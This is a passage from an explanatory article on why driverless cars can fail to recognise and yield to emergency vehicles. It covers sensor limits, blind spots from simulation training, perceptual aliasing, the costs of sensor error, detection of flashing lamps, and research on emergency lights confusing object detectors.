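# Why driverless cars can fail to recognise emergency vehicles: sensor limits, missing training examples and the gap between simulation and road

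## The ambulance example and what a driverless car must recognise

A driverless car is a road vehicle in which software does all the driving, with nobody at the wheel to take over. Traffic law requires other road users to make way for ambulances, fire engines and police cars on emergency calls. To comply, the software has to recognise the emergency vehicle in its sensor data, apply the rule, and depart from the car's normal course in a way that suits the street. Driverless cars do not always manage this. In July 2026 NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters.

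In an imaginary case from the research literature, engineers train a driverless car in simulation and fit it with no sensor that could tell an ambulance from a large white car. The car is driving down a highway when a nearby ambulance switches on its siren, and the car continues at the same speed. It does so even though no part of it has broken, because its software treats the ambulance like any large white car.

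### Where the example comes from

The ambulance example developed in stages. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 conference paper from MIT and Microsoft Research, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues imagined a driving simulator with everything a program needs to learn how to drive, turn and stop, but no emergency vehicles. They wrote that an agent (the learning program) trained in such a simulator "will confidently keep driving rather than pull over" when it meets an ambulance or fire engine on a real road. They attributed the failure to the simulator and mentioned neither a white car nor the driverless car's sensors.

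The white car and the sensors entered the example in January 2019, in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, an MIT News press article by Rob Matheson. It describes a driverless car that "wasn't trained, and more importantly doesn't have the sensors necessary" to tell large white cars from ambulances with red, flashing lights. Whoever first thought of the white car, the researchers used it in their own work a year later. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) opens with a figure of an agent to which an ambulance and a "big white car" look identical.

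The ambulance example is a thought experiment. The researchers ran their tests on two simple video games, not on a car, so the example illustrates how a failure could happen but gives no evidence of how often one does.

### From the sensors to the steering

A driverless car processes information in stages, starting with its sensors. Cameras record colour and can read signs. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. Some cars also carry microphones. Perception is the part of the driving software that turns these data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with the position, speed and type of each. The planner, another part of the software, uses that description to choose the car's path and speed.

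Companies divide the work in different ways. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the industry began with many small modules, each for a task such as finding pedestrians, following cars or noticing when a light turns green. The company says it has since moved to a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, together with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can carry detail for which there is no label. Another component predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law.

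Whatever the layout, the planner has only the information that perception passes on. If the description reads "large vehicle, white, thirty metres behind, closing fast", with no entry for a siren or a flashing lamp, nothing in it would prompt even an excellent planner to pull over. A description that reads "ambulance, lights on, approaching from behind" is just as useless if the planner has no response to it. Embeddings may preserve a difference between two vehicles without a label for it, but presumably only if something in training favoured keeping that difference. The same loss can occur inside the single network that some developers use to go from camera image to steering command, and engineers will find it harder to locate there.

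### Training a policy in simulation

A policy is a learned rule that assigns an action to each situation as the car represents it. Engineers can produce one through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Doing this from scratch with a real car in traffic would be slow and dangerous, so the software practises in a simulator, a program that generates virtual roads and traffic. Waymo trains its driving software this way. Waymo points out that replaying a recorded drive is not enough, because the recorded traffic does not respond to what the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves. Learning to yield requires this kind of simulation, because the ambulance must be able to get past once the car moves aside.

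In a simulator without emergency vehicles, a car that pulls over for no visible reason loses time and gains nothing, so training always rewards driving on. The resulting policy is correct for the simulator, and ten times as many simulated hours would only reinforce it.

Training at a large company today is richer than this. Waymo also corrects its software using events from its real driving. In February 2026 it presented a newer simulator that can generate camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can set up such a scene with a short text prompt, but someone still has to think of asking for the ambulance and reward the car for letting it through.

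### Five steps in giving way

Giving way looks like a single act. It takes five steps, and a car can get four of them right and still block an ambulance:

1. detect the vehicle, that is, register that something is there and moving;
2. recognise that it is on call;
3. locate it and establish its direction of travel;
4. infer what the situation requires;
5. carry that out.

The car in the example detects the ambulance as a large object and would not drive into it, but it fails to recognise it as an ambulance. Developers have built software to close this gap. Buehler (2023), an engineer at the driverless-car developer Motional, described a vehicle coming up fast from behind. Cameras, radar and lidar easily track it, measure its speed and classify it as a car or truck. Those measurements have not always been enough to distinguish an emergency vehicle from somebody driving badly in a hurry, so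 the company added a second vision network to supply the missing context.

In *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued that a car in city traffic must know both that an emergency vehicle is present and where it is relative to the car before it can choose a proper action. According to the *Audio* documentation for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the siren module outputs whether a siren is on, whether its source is approaching, departing or stationary, and where the source is. Any one of these outputs can be wrong while the others are right. A car that correctly detects a siren but wrongly classes its source as departing may well set off again into the ambulance's path.

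How the car should then respond depends on the layout of the street. Section 21806 of California's Vehicle Code, as quoted by the City of Irvine, requires drivers to move immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed, unless a traffic officer directs otherwise. The California Highway Patrol's shorter version tells drivers to yield, move right and stop "as reasonably necessary", which leaves much to judgement. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) describes two different responses: the car may pull over for a siren from behind, but yield at an intersection for one from ahead. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* describes a real case in which one of its cars was waiting at a traffic light. When the light turned green, the software had already detected an ambulance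 approaching from the right, and the car stayed where it was until the ambulance had crossed. A car that always steered for the kerb when it heard a siren would have handled this badly.

A car can get everything else right and still fail to carry out its decision. Parked cars may fill the kerb, or the only free space may be inside an intersection that the car should keep clear. The car may also move too late.

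A bystander who sees a driverless car blocking an ambulance may not be able to tell why. The car may have failed to recognise the ambulance, but it could also have misjudged the ambulance's direction or been unable to pull over because the kerb was blocked.

### Which vehicles count

The example breaks down at recognition, and "emergency vehicle" is too vague a description of what the car must recognise. California's rule, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21806*, provides a clearer test. Drivers must give way upon the immediate approach of an authorised emergency vehicle that is sounding a siren and has at least one lit red lamp, visible in normal conditions from 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) in front. The passage doesn't mention shape, paint or lettering. Lamp colours and rules differ elsewhere, but four awkward cases show what follows from a test of this kind.

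Nobody has to yield to an ambulance returning from a hospital with its lights and siren off, and a car that pulled over for it would be a nuisance and perhaps a hazard. The crew can switch the lights and siren on in a second, and other traffic must then yield, though the ambulance's size, colour and outline stay the same. The research literature has not always been careful about this distinction. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that a state with an ambulance requires the car to pull over and stop, which, taken literally, would include ambulances that are not responding to an emergency. MIT News was more exact, describing an ambulance with flashing lights and a siren that comes on partway through the example. Until the siren came on, the car was right to treat the ambulance like any other large white vehicle.

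An unmarked police car looks like an ordinary saloon, but when its siren is on and a red lamp is lit, drivers must give way to it as they would to a fire engine. Waymo's engineers had such cars in mind in 2017 when they arranged a test day with the police and fire services of Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that a few undercover vehicles took part alongside the ambulances and fire trucks. If the police car had its lamp lit but its siren off, the Californian rule would not strictly apply, although moving aside for it would hardly be wrong.

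A siren may also come from a side street, behind a row of buildings, where the car's cameras cannot see the vehicle. The car needs to establish that a siren is on, roughly where it is, and whether it is coming closer, but it cannot and need not determine whether the vehicle is an ambulance. The steps can happen out of order here, because the car may recognise the siren through its microphones before its cameras detect the vehicle.

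Finally, a tow truck with flashing amber lights is large and conspicuous, but it has no red lamp or siren, so the duty in section 21806 does not apply. A car may still need to be cautious around the truck for other reasons. A detector that reacts to any flashing roof light would mistake the truck for an emergency vehicle.

Recognising ambulances is not enough. A driverless car may also have to yield to an unmarked police car or to a siren whose source it cannot see, while an ambulance with its lights off may not require it to yield. The car must instead recognise an *active emergency vehicle*, a term Apollo also uses. This is an ambulance, fire engine or police car on call, with lights or siren on, to which other traffic must yield. California's rule requires both lights and siren, but this definition accepts either because rules differ elsewhere and a car often receives only one of the two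 signals at first. A vehicle is active only some of the time, so a label that gives only its type does not record whether it is active.

### Missing sensors and missing examples

The press version of the example combines two faults in one sentence, missing sensors and missing training, which are easy to confuse because they have the same result on the highway. Comparing two recordings from the car's own sensors, one made beside an active ambulance and one beside a white car of the same size in the same place, would show which fault is present. If the recordings are the same, training cannot help because the software has no difference to learn from. The car needs new equipment, such as a microphone, a colour camera, or a receiver for a radio message from the ambulance. If the recordings differ, the sensors are adequate, and the software needs examples of active emergency vehicles, along with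 rewards or human demonstrations that teach it to yield.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued that an agent that cannot distinguish two situations can never learn the best action for both, "regardless of the quantity of simulation-based training experience". This is always true of a car without the necessary sensors. If a car has the sensors but trained in a simulator with no ambulances, the limit can be removed by adding ambulances on call to the simulator and penalising the car for obstructing them. The follow-up paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), fits this second car better. It describes limits in the simulated world that lead an agent to ignore features that matter in the open world, and an agent can only ignore features it could in principle have used.

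In 2017, Waymo addressed both faults together. Its new minivans had an audio system that the company said could pick up sirens from twice as far away as the previous one, and on the test day in Chandler the cars recorded the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles at many speeds, distances and angles. The microphones and the siren recordings would each have been of little use without the other.

A car with cameras, lidar, radar and microphones receives some signal that distinguishes an active ambulance, at least at close range and in decent weather. Its more likely weakness is how its software was trained to interpret that signal, so the press article's "more importantly" probably puts the emphasis in the wrong place for such a car. A car with fewer sensors may lack both the signal and the training to interpret it. Its engineers could add a microphone, see no change in its behaviour, and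 wrongly conclude that sound does not help, when the software has never been trained on sirens.

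## When two situations look identical to the car

A car with no microphone or colour camera may receive the same readings from an ambulance on call as from a white van of the same size, speed and position. This is *state aliasing*, in which the car represents two different situations the same way and so must treat them alike. It can arise at the sensors, if the readings are the same, or later, if the perception system discards a difference that the sensors recorded.

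Most aliasing is harmless. A car doesn't need to distinguish a van full of bread from one full of furniture, and software that preserved every such difference would have far more situations to learn. Aliasing usually causes problems when two situations share a representation but require different actions.

### The definition of a blind spot

In their 2018 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues formally defined this problem using two sets of states. A real-world state is the true condition of the surroundings, and a simulator state is the description available to the agent. Because that description lacks some features, many real states map to one simulator state. "Large white vehicle, thirty metres behind" might describe a removal van, an ambulance returning from a hospital or an ambulance on call.

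The definition also needs a standard for judging actions. An oracle, for instance a person who can see the real state, supplies a function A(r, a). It equals 0 if action a is acceptable in real state r, and 1 if it is not. Write π for the learned policy, so that π(s) is the action the agent takes in simulator state s. Then s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that maps to s.

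A single bad case is enough to make a state a blind spot. A car could meet ten thousand removal vans and rightly drive on each time, but the state would still be a blind spot if an ambulance on call looked the same to the car and driving on would be wrong. The definition therefore identifies where a car can go wrong, but not how often it will.

Whether a state is a blind spot also depends on how strict the oracle is. In the experiments, a strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted any action whose expected reward was within a set margin of the best. The same agent has more blind spots under the strict oracle. Before anyone can count a driverless car's blind spots, somebody has to decide whether stopping for a removal van is unacceptable or merely annoying.

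One of the researchers' two games illustrates the definition. The player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and the agent's description of the game consists of three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position, the fruit's horizontal position and the fruit's height. In training, all the fruit is good, and the agent scores more the closer it gets to the fruit. In the test version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly underneath it. None of the three numbers records whether the fruit is good or bad, so the agent moves under bad fruit just as it learned to move under good fruit in training.

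### Earlier work on perceptual aliasing

The problem is much older than driverless cars. Whitehead and Ballard named it perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). They studied a program that learned to move blocks and could attend to only two places in the scene at a time. It described the scene in 20 bits, mostly about those two places. Two different arrangements of blocks produced the same 20 bits if the program was attending to similar parts of each.

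They also analysed a task with eight positions in a row and a reward at the right-hand end, where the best policy is always to move right. They gave the third and sixth positions the same internal state. The learning program then assigned this merged state a single value, somewhere between the low value of the third position and the higher value of the sixth. As a result, it rated stepping back from the fourth position to the third above going on to the fifth, and it learned to step back. Even when it started with the best policy, it drifted away from it and never settled on another. Moving right was the best action in both merged positions, so a policy could have treated them alike and still been the best one. The problem arose because the learning method bases the value of an action partly on the value of the state it leads to.

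A few years later, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how much reward an agent can lose by confusing two states. In their example, the two states look the same, and the agent has two actions, each right in one state and wrong in the other. The right action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves it where it is. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step, but one that always responds to the same observation with the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. R can be any size, so the loss has no upper limit.

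Such problems are usually modelled mathematically as *partially observable Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the decision-maker sees the whole state at each step, and what happens next depends only on that state and the chosen action. In the partially observable kind, the decision-maker instead receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, trace the approach to operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. They and others brought it into artificial intelligence.

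In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply this setting by modelling the simulator as an ordinary decision process, because the agent's representation contains everything that matters there. They model the real world as a partially observable one, because the same representation leaves something out. On this account, when the car leaves the simulator, it faces a task for which its description of the surroundings is incomplete, rather than becoming worse at the task it already had.

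### Why more training does not help

The claim that no amount of simulated training can solve the problem rests on three premises:

1. The policy chooses an action from the car's representation alone.
2. An ambulance on call and a large white van have the same representation.
3. No action is acceptable in both situations.

The first two premises imply that the car does the same thing in both situations, and the third implies that this is unacceptable in at least one of them. Every policy that uses this representation, including those nobody has tried, therefore has a blind spot there.

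This limit applies however long the software is trained. Training can change the car's response to a "large white vehicle behind" from driving on to pulling over, but it cannot make the car respond differently to a van and an ambulance while both fall under that description. Extra experience gives the software a more accurate estimate of how each action turns out on average across vans and ambulances. Randomising the response does not solve the problem either. If the car pulled over for a random half of large white vehicles, it would still obstruct half of the ambulances and hold up traffic for half of the vans.

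Training can teach a car to tell two situations apart unless its sensor readings are the same in both, as they are when the car lacks the sensors needed to detect the difference.

The third premise is stronger than the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues use. They assume that the *best* actions differ and conclude that the agent cannot learn to act optimally in both situations. A compromise may still be possible. On a wide road, a car could slow a little and keep to the right whenever a large white vehicle came up behind it. This would do little harm if the vehicle was a van and would give an ambulance space to pass. A lenient oracle might accept this in both cases, and then the state would not be a blind spot. But California's rule requires the car to stop, and on a narrow street slowing down might only delay the ambulance further.

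A car that cannot tell some situations apart may still drive fairly well overall. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, policies that use only the current observation can perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best such policy is computationally hard in general. How much the car's driving suffers depends on how often the confused situations occur and how serious each mistake is.

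### What a sensor is worth

In an invented example, a car without a suitable sensor has many encounters with other vehicles, and 1 in 1,000 involves an active emergency vehicle. A needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a failure to yield does 100. The units could stand for delay, risk or money.

If the car always drives on, it fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters, for an average penalty of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 per encounter. If it always stops, it stops needlessly in 999 encounters out of 1,000, for an average of 0.999. The penalty for driving on is about ten times smaller, so a learning program that minimises the average penalty will settle on driving on. The car then obstructs every ambulance it meets, even though its learning has worked perfectly and no other policy available to it has a lower average penalty.

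Let p be the probability that the other vehicle is active. The expected loss is 100p from driving on and 1 − p from stopping. These are equal when p = 1/101, or about 1%. Above that probability, the car should stop, even when the stop will probably be unnecessary.

An added sensor might raise an alarm for 95% of active emergency vehicles and, falsely, for 1% of everything else. In 100,000 encounters, 100 involve an active emergency vehicle. The sensor detects 95 of these and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 encounters. The probability of an active vehicle after an alarm is therefore 95 in 1,094, or about 8.7%. This is far above the break-even point, so the car should stop. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 1 in 20,000, and the car should drive on.

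| What the car does | Failures to yield per 100,000 encounters | Needless stops per 100,000 encounters | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives on | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always stops | 0 | 99,900 | 0.999 |
| Stops when the sensor raises an alarm | 5 | 999 | 0.015 |

The sensor cuts the average cost by 85%, although more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Two thirds of the remaining cost comes from those false alarms and one third from the five missed vehicles. More training could not have achieved this reduction without the sensor, because the software had only one average probability for all encounters. The sensor divides the encounters into two groups with very different probabilities, so the policy can respond differently to each.

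A high hit rate does not guarantee a useful sensor. If the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%, with hits still at 95%, the probability after an alarm would fall just below the break-even point. The best policy would then be to ignore the alarm and drive on, so the sensor would be useless. The same would happen if the false alarm rate stayed at 1% but active emergency vehicles were ten times rarer. To judge a siren detector, engineers therefore need to know its false alarm rate in ordinary traffic as well as its hit rate, and to estimate how often the car meets a real siren.

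The better policy also depends on the assumed penalties. If the penalty for failing to yield had been 1,000 units instead of 100, the car without a sensor would have scored slightly better by stopping at every encounter than by never stopping. No sensible developer would deploy a car that always stopped. A car without the right information can behave badly under either policy, and raising the penalty in training cannot replace the missing information.

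A second reading can also help. In the tiger problem, a standard exercise that Sutton and Barto describe in *Reinforcement Learning*, a player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. For a small penalty, the player can listen, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, hearing the tiger twice on the same side raises the player's confidence from 85% to about 97%. By the same reasoning, two independent alarms from the car's sensor would raise the probability of an active emergency vehicle from 8.7% to about 90%. But waiting for the second alarm takes time, and the errors may well not be independent, because a car alarm that sounds like a siren now will probably still sound like one a second later.

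### Size and colour as substitutes for a sensor

A car that cannot recognise ambulances can still use features that tend to go with them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on this when they assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent already has, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The car could perhaps learn to yield to large white vehicles without needing a siren detector.

If 1 large white vehicle in 50 is an active ambulance, the average penalty for driving on when the car meets such a vehicle is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the average penalty for stopping is 0.98. Stopping is now the better action, and a learning program would learn to stop if it had ambulances in its training and separated vehicles by size and colour. The car would yield to every active ambulance of this kind, but 49 of every 50 stops would be needless.

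How well this works depends on how common such vehicles are. If every active emergency vehicle were large and white, the earlier rate of 1 in 1,000 would make large white vehicles 5% of all encounters. In 100,000 encounters, the car would then stop needlessly 4,900 times, at an average cost of 0.049. That is half the cost of always driving on and more than three times the cost with the sensor. Size and colour would in effect be a sensor with a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of about 5%. The hit rate is perfect only because of the assumption, since the car would still miss a red fire engine or an unmarked police car.

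Correlated features therefore weaken the second premise, because they divide one group of situations that the car confuses into smaller groups in which ambulances are more or less common. Within the group of large white vehicles, though, an ambulance on call and a removal van still share a representation. If the car stops for both, it no longer misses the ambulance but stops needlessly for the van. That state is still a blind spot if stopping in a live lane for a removal van is unacceptable. Needless stops can also be dangerous on a fast road, because the driver behind has no reason to expect them.

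The researchers warned that updating the policy for situations that look alike could be "costly and dangerous". They proposed instead that the agent use features such as size and colour to predict where it might be wrong, and ask a human for help there. This lets the car keep its driving policy unchanged, but a human must be available and answer in time.

Several weak clues together may be much more informative than size and colour. A large white vehicle that is closing fast while other drivers move over is far more likely to be responding to an emergency than one that is keeping pace with traffic. If the representation includes these clues, the two situations no longer look the same. But a car can only tell that a vehicle is gaining on it, or that other drivers are moving over, by comparing one moment with another.

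### What memory can separate

The first premise was that the policy uses only the current representation. A single camera image may catch an ambulance's flashing lamp while it is dark, which makes the ambulance look like one with its lights off. A few more images would reveal the flashing. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) states that, to avoid perceptual aliasing, an agent needs a memory of past observations, actions or rewards. The policy can then choose actions based on the history, which may differ even when two situations look identical at one moment.

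In the two-state example from Singh and colleagues, an agent that remembers its last action can avoid almost all of the loss by alternating between the two actions. At worst, it loses R once and then earns R at every step. This works because the agent's last action helps determine its current state. A car's last action doesn't determine whether the vehicle behind it is an ambulance, so the car needs a history of what its sensors recorded.

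In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum trained an early driving program to weave through simulated highway traffic with faster and slower trucks. The program could look in only one direction at a time, but a separate signal indicated when a fast truck close behind was honking. It lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point for each step that a fast truck honked at it, and it gained 0.1 for clear progress. To choose well, it sometimes had to remember what had happened up to three steps back, such as what it had seen in another lane before looking away.

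Remembering everything would have been impractical. The agent had more than 2,500 possible sensor states, which gives over 15 billion possible sequences of three. McCallum's method began with no distinctions and added one, whether a current feature or a memory, only if a statistical test showed that it helped to predict reward. It ended with 143 internal states and did better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand. If the simulated traffic contains no ambulances, or if blocking one carries no penalty, remembering a flash or a siren does not help to predict reward, so a method of this kind will not keep that memory.

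The car's memory must also reach back far enough. As *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* points out, an agent with a fixed window of recent observations cannot use information that falls outside it. Suppose a car sees an ambulance with its lights on, and a lorry then hides the ambulance for ten seconds. If the car remembers only the last two seconds, it soon has no record of the ambulance. A robotaxi that loses sight of a traffic officer has a similar problem. A longer memory solves this but creates a smaller problem, which is that the information may be out of date if the crew has since switched off the lights or turned into a side street.

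A record of past sensor readings cannot help if the sensors never captured the difference. The three premises apply to whole histories of readings as they did to single moments, so if two histories are identical, the car takes the same action after both. In the original example, the ambulance is already nearby when its siren comes on. It was not an active emergency vehicle before then, so a perfect record of its approach would not help. Afterwards, a car without a microphone or a colour camera can use only the movement of the ambulance and the surrounding traffic. If the ambulance accelerates and other drivers make way, the histories begin to differ, although Motional found that movement alone did not always distinguish an emergency vehicle from an impatient driver. If the ambulance is stuck behind the car at the speed of the traffic, its movement may be no different from a van's, in which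 case the car will hold it up even with a complete record of past readings.

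## What cameras, lidar and radar can tell about an emergency vehicle

An ambulance responding to an emergency differs from a white van in its body, markings, lamps and siren, and often in its speed. Each sensor registers only some of these differences. The table shows what cameras, lidar and radar can record at close range in clear weather.

| Difference | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
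| Body shape and roof light bar | Yes, with enough light | Yes | Rough size only |
| Colours and lettering | Yes | No, though reflective strips return more laser light | No |
| Lamps lit and flashing | Yes | No | No |
| Distance | Estimated from the image | Measured | Measured |
| Speed | Estimated from successive images | Usually calculated from successive scans | Measured |

Lidar and radar measure only reflections of their own signals, so their readings stay the same when the crew of a parked ambulance switches on its emergency lights. Only the camera can then distinguish the active ambulance from an inactive one, and none of the three sensors can detect the siren.

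The other sensors can still help the software locate vehicles in the camera image. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system from Aurora, a driverless-vehicle developer whose test fleet carried lidar and cameras. Tracking software represents each nearby vehicle as a three-dimensional box. The system projects the box into the forward camera's image and cuts out a square around the vehicle. A neural network then estimates the probability that the square shows an emergency vehicle with a lit lamp.

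### Range, darkness and weather

Waymo says that its sixth-generation sensors cover the car's surroundings up to 500 metres away. Recognising a lamp requires much more detail than detecting a vehicle, so it is only possible at shorter distances. Aurora's system ignored any vehicle less than 18 pixels wide. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels across and the vehicle is 2 metres wide. With a 60-degree lens, the vehicle would be 18 pixels wide at about 200 metres. With a 180-degree lens, it would be that small at about 70 metres, ignoring the lens's distortion. Wide lenses let a car use fewer cameras, but they shorten the range at which it can recognise vehicles.

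Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues measured this range on a test car in Valencia (*A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection Using Color Attention*, 2026). The car had four 180-degree cameras, at the front, at the rear and on the side mirrors. Their software looks for lit blue lamps without first finding a vehicle. The researchers placed a second car with one small blue lamp at various distances and angles, and counted the frames in which the system found the lamp.

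| Distance | Frames with the lamp detected, day | Frames with the lamp detected, night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100% | 100% |
| 30 m | 98.3% | 100% |
| 40 m | 63.4% | 99.2% |
| 50 m | 22.9% | 93.1% |
| 60 m | 6.4% | 59.3% |
| 70 m | 0% | 31.2% |

The lamp was weaker than those on most emergency vehicles, so a full light bar should be detectable from farther away. Even so, the car would have little time to react in daylight. An ambulance gaining on it at 10 metres per second covers the last 40 metres in four seconds, and the car may need most of that to find a gap at the kerb. The lamp is easier to detect in the dark because it stands out more against its background.

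Rain, dirt and ice can cover a camera's lens. Waymo fits its cameras with cleaning systems and says that lidar and radar provide backup when a camera's view is limited. However, lidar and radar can't measure everything a camera can. In heavy snow, the radar may still track a large vehicle coming up from behind, but the car can't detect the vehicle's lights until the camera's view clears.

A lorry in the way blocks both cameras and lidar. Sometimes only the ambulance's roof lamps show above the traffic. The Valencia system could still detect the ambulance, because it needs only one lit lamp. Aurora's system might miss it, because it must first track a vehicle and crop it from the image. *DeepSignals* (2019), an earlier method for reading turn signals and emergency lights, labels a hidden lamp "unknown" instead of "off", so the software doesn't treat an ambulance as inactive just because its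 lamps are hidden.

### Recognising a flashing light

The United Nations' *Uniform Provisions Concerning the Approval of Special Warning Lamps for Motor Vehicles* (2004) require blue and amber warning lamps to flash between two and four times a second. Each flash may take up at most 40% of the cycle, and the lamp must then stay dark for at least a tenth of a second.

A lamp may flash twice a second, with each flash lasting 0.2 seconds, the longest these rules allow. A camera recording at 30 frames a second, with negligible exposure times, would show the lamp lit in 6 of the 15 frames in each half-second cycle and dark in the other 9. A system that relied on one frame would therefore miss the lamp 60% of the time, even if it never misread an image. Any ten frames in a row, which take a third of a second, would include at least one with the lamp lit, but a steady blue shop sign would also appear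 lit in that frame. To establish that the lamp is flashing, the system has to follow it through at least one full cycle, and preferably several.

Software can misread a flashing lamp if it analyses too few frames a second. A lamp that flashes four times a second stays lit for at most a tenth of a second each time, so the software needs at least ten frames a second to be sure of catching every flash. At only two frames a second, it would catch the lamp at the same point in its cycle each time, and the lamp would seem to be always lit or always dark.

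Aurora's system handles flashing lights by combining results from several frames. It stores up to 25 of the latest single-frame results for each vehicle and classifies the vehicle as active if it has at least 6 results and more than half are positive. Fan and colleagues found that, compared with a rule that accepted any positive frame, this majority rule raised precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by 9.87% and lowered recall, the share of active vehicles detected, by 0.51%. Requiring 70% of the frames to be positive lowered recall by 20%.

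A single flashing lamp would fail the majority vote. In the example above, any 25 consecutive frames include between 7 and 12 with the lamp lit, so even a perfect detector would never produce the 13 positive results required. The rule suits Aurora's recordings because most active vehicles there had several lamps flashing at different times, and all were dark at once in only 8.2% of frames. The rule could miss an unmarked police car with one lamp behind the windscreen. A threshold of 30% would detect such a car most of the time, and in Aurora's tests it did about as well overall as 50%.

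Voting across frames reduces false warnings, but it also shortens the range at which a system can detect an emergency vehicle, so real warnings come later. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues' system finds the lamp in 22.9% of frames at 50 metres by day. They argue that a few positive frames are enough to alert a driver, which would make the system useful at that distance. Aurora's rule would reject a vehicle with so few positive frames.

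LED lamps also flicker much faster than they flash, because their electronics often control brightness by switching the light on and off too quickly for people to notice. TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a guide from a Japanese driving-software company, explains that a camera misses the lamp if the LED emits no light during the exposure. Suppose the LED emits a 1-millisecond pulse every 10 milliseconds within each flash. A 1-millisecond exposure then catches part of a pulse only 20% of the time, which cuts the share of lit frames in the earlier example from 40% to 8%. A 10-millisecond exposure would always catch some light, but it could overexpose the image in sunshine and blur moving objects.

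Flicker depends on exposure time, the timing of the sensor's readout, the way the camera combines exposures, and the lamp's frequency and brightness, according to *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021). It can also make a steady light appear to flash. Imatest (2020), a company that makes image-testing software, notes that emergency lights should flash in the image while brake and tail lights should look constant. If a tail light flickers in the recording, software that looks for flashing lights could mistake it for an emergency lamp.

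Other light sources cause confusion even without flicker. Aurora's early model raised false alarms for brake lights in a queue ahead, flashing lights on construction vehicles and reflections of the sun. The engineers collected examples that the model had marked as active, whether correctly or not, labelled them and retrained the model on them. This retraining and artificial variation of the image crops together raised precision by 10.4% at a fixed recall of 80%.

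Colour helps to exclude some of these sources, but a bright lamp can overexpose the sensor and appear nearly white. Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues therefore added a step that emphasises blue and bluish-white pixels before the detector processes the image. This step reduced missed detections by 35.2% and false ones by 23.1%. On the test images, the finished system found 94.1% of active vehicles, and 94.9% of its detections were correct. But those images came from online videos of emergency vehicles on call, and Fan and colleagues had already objected that emergency vehicles are unrealistically common in such videos. In ordinary traffic, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

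### The PaniCar study

Flashing lamps can also make it harder for software to detect the vehicle carrying them. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in object detectors, programs that find cars, people and other things in an image. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software discards objects that score below a set threshold. The study followed several crashes of Tesla cars into parked emergency vehicles. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) reported on an earlier version of the study, which called the effect EpileptiCar.

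The researchers recorded video with two Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching the road. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a system from a company that the study calls "manufacturer C". They also used a smartphone and five dashboard devices, from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They attached emergency lights bought online to ordinary cars and filmed the cars with the lights off and then on.

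They then ran four freely available detectors on the video: YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. All four had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The detectors only had to find a car, which is easier than recognising an emergency vehicle.

In the Tesla video, the car was a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights. While the lights were off, the detectors found it with confidence above 0.9. After the lights came on, the scores from YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In one frame with the lights on, SSD's confidence was 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame with them off. A driving system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would repeatedly lose and regain the car.

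In video from the AZDOME device, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor in the laboratory measured the same rhythm in the lamp's output. The researchers attribute these swings to flare, which is light that scatters inside the lens and changes the car's colours in the image.

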